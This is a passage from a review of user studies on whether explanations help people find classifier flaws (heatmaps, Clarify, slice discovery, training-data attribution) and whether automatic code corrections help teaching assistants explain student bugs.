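In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. Fifty-four people acted as testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs, the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. The ratings for the background classifier varied widely, and some people still recommended it. People rejected a classifier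 trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation they tested helped people detect the problem. With the warning, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. It measures how much the classifier's answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, that someone has chosen in advance.

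Non-experts did much better in *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024). The 26 participants saw images from one class, split into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. They completed a sentence saying what the AI often gets wrong, for instance with "red" if it mistook red squares for ovals. The system then sorted the images by that description using CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase matches an image. The system showed participants how well their description separated errors from successes, so they could try again.

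Lee and colleagues retrained the classifiers, using these descriptions to adjust how much each training image counted. Accuracy on the worst-performing groups rose by an average of 17.1% across two datasets. One expert also used the system on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found 31 groups that the classifier handled badly. Retraining raised the average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2%.

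The results probably differed mainly because people using Clarify could compare errors with successes. A heatmap for a single picture of a bird doesn't offer that comparison, and a classifier that relies on the sky may make no errors on the available pictures. The tasks also differed. People in one study decided whether to recommend a classifier, while people in the other described a classifier's mistakes. The retraining results are good evidence that the descriptions identified real weaknesses.

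*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a human evaluation of slice discovery, shows that such a description may fit most of the images in a group even though the model does well on other images that fit it. Suppose 18 of 20 errors show dogs on grass. If the collection contains 1,000 pictures of dogs on grass and the model gets the other 982 right, grass is unlikely to be the cause. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group of images. Clarify's score for each description guards against the first problem because it also takes into account the images the model gets right.

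Few of these experiments resemble an engineer's ordinary work. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers about explanations that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The developers wanted to use these explanations to follow up their own hunches while debugging, and needed them to be stable. They generally preferred explanations based on groups of training examples over ones based on single examples.

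### Corrected student programs

The most encouraging study of whether corrections help people explain errors comes from teaching. In *Assisting Teaching Assistants with Automatic Code Corrections*, Malysheva and Kelleher (2022) recruited undergraduates who help beginners with programming. In the main experiment, 17 of them worked on eight faulty Python programs written by real students. They had to fix each program, then write to the student explaining what was wrong. For half of the programs, they saw a corrected version beside the original, with the differences highlighted.

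With the corrected version, the assistants finished 29% faster and ran about two fewer tests per program. The researchers also counted how many individual bugs the assistants fixed and how many they explained.

| | Without a corrected version | With a corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 86 of 133 (65%) | 130 of 134 (97%) |
| Bugs explained | 86 of 133 (65%) | 113 of 134 (84%) |

Corrections therefore helped with explanations, but more with repairs. Assistants fixed at least 17 bugs in the second column without explaining them. One program contained a strange calculation that almost always came to zero. Across both experiments, 11 assistants fixed it, and 5 of them left it out of their explanation. Malysheva and Kelleher suggest that the 5 may not have understood the correction well enough to discuss it. Other omissions look more like lapses of attention, since assistants often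 forgot to mention bugs of one or two characters next to a larger one.

A second experiment measured the effect of bad corrections, which passed all the tests but contained errors or unnecessary changes. Bad corrections slowed the assistants down. The assistants explained 30 of 36 bugs with bad corrections and 35 of 44 with good ones. There was no sign that bad corrections made their explanations worse, but five people are too few to rule that out.

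The assistants sometimes produced bad corrections. In an exercise about egg cartons, three of them saw that a single test was failing and added a special case for it. The program then passed every test but was still wrong. Judging a corrector only by its accuracy carries the same risk.

These results don't transfer easily to neural networks, because a student's program is itself the process that produces the wrong answer. An assistant can read the faulty line, change it, and run the program to see what happens. In 81 of the 173 exercises they completed, the assistants changed the program again after it passed, and the videos show that they did this to check what they were telling the student. Someone looking at a redrawn digit can't do the same, because the correction changes only the image, and the fault is somewhere in the classifier's weights.

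A student also has a plan for how the program should work, and a good correction preserves it. Half of the 22 assistants said that working out the student's logic was the hardest part. The correcting algorithm had the same difficulty with the program containing the strange calculation. It replaced the student's unusual method with a common one, so the researchers had to write a faithful correction by hand. A network's weights come from training, so there is usually no intended computation to compare the network's actual computation with.

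Even for programs, the researchers counted a bug as explained if the message would help the student fix it. They didn't ask the students why they had made the mistake. An assistant could explain that `<=` should be `<` without knowing whether the student had misunderstood loops or made a typo.
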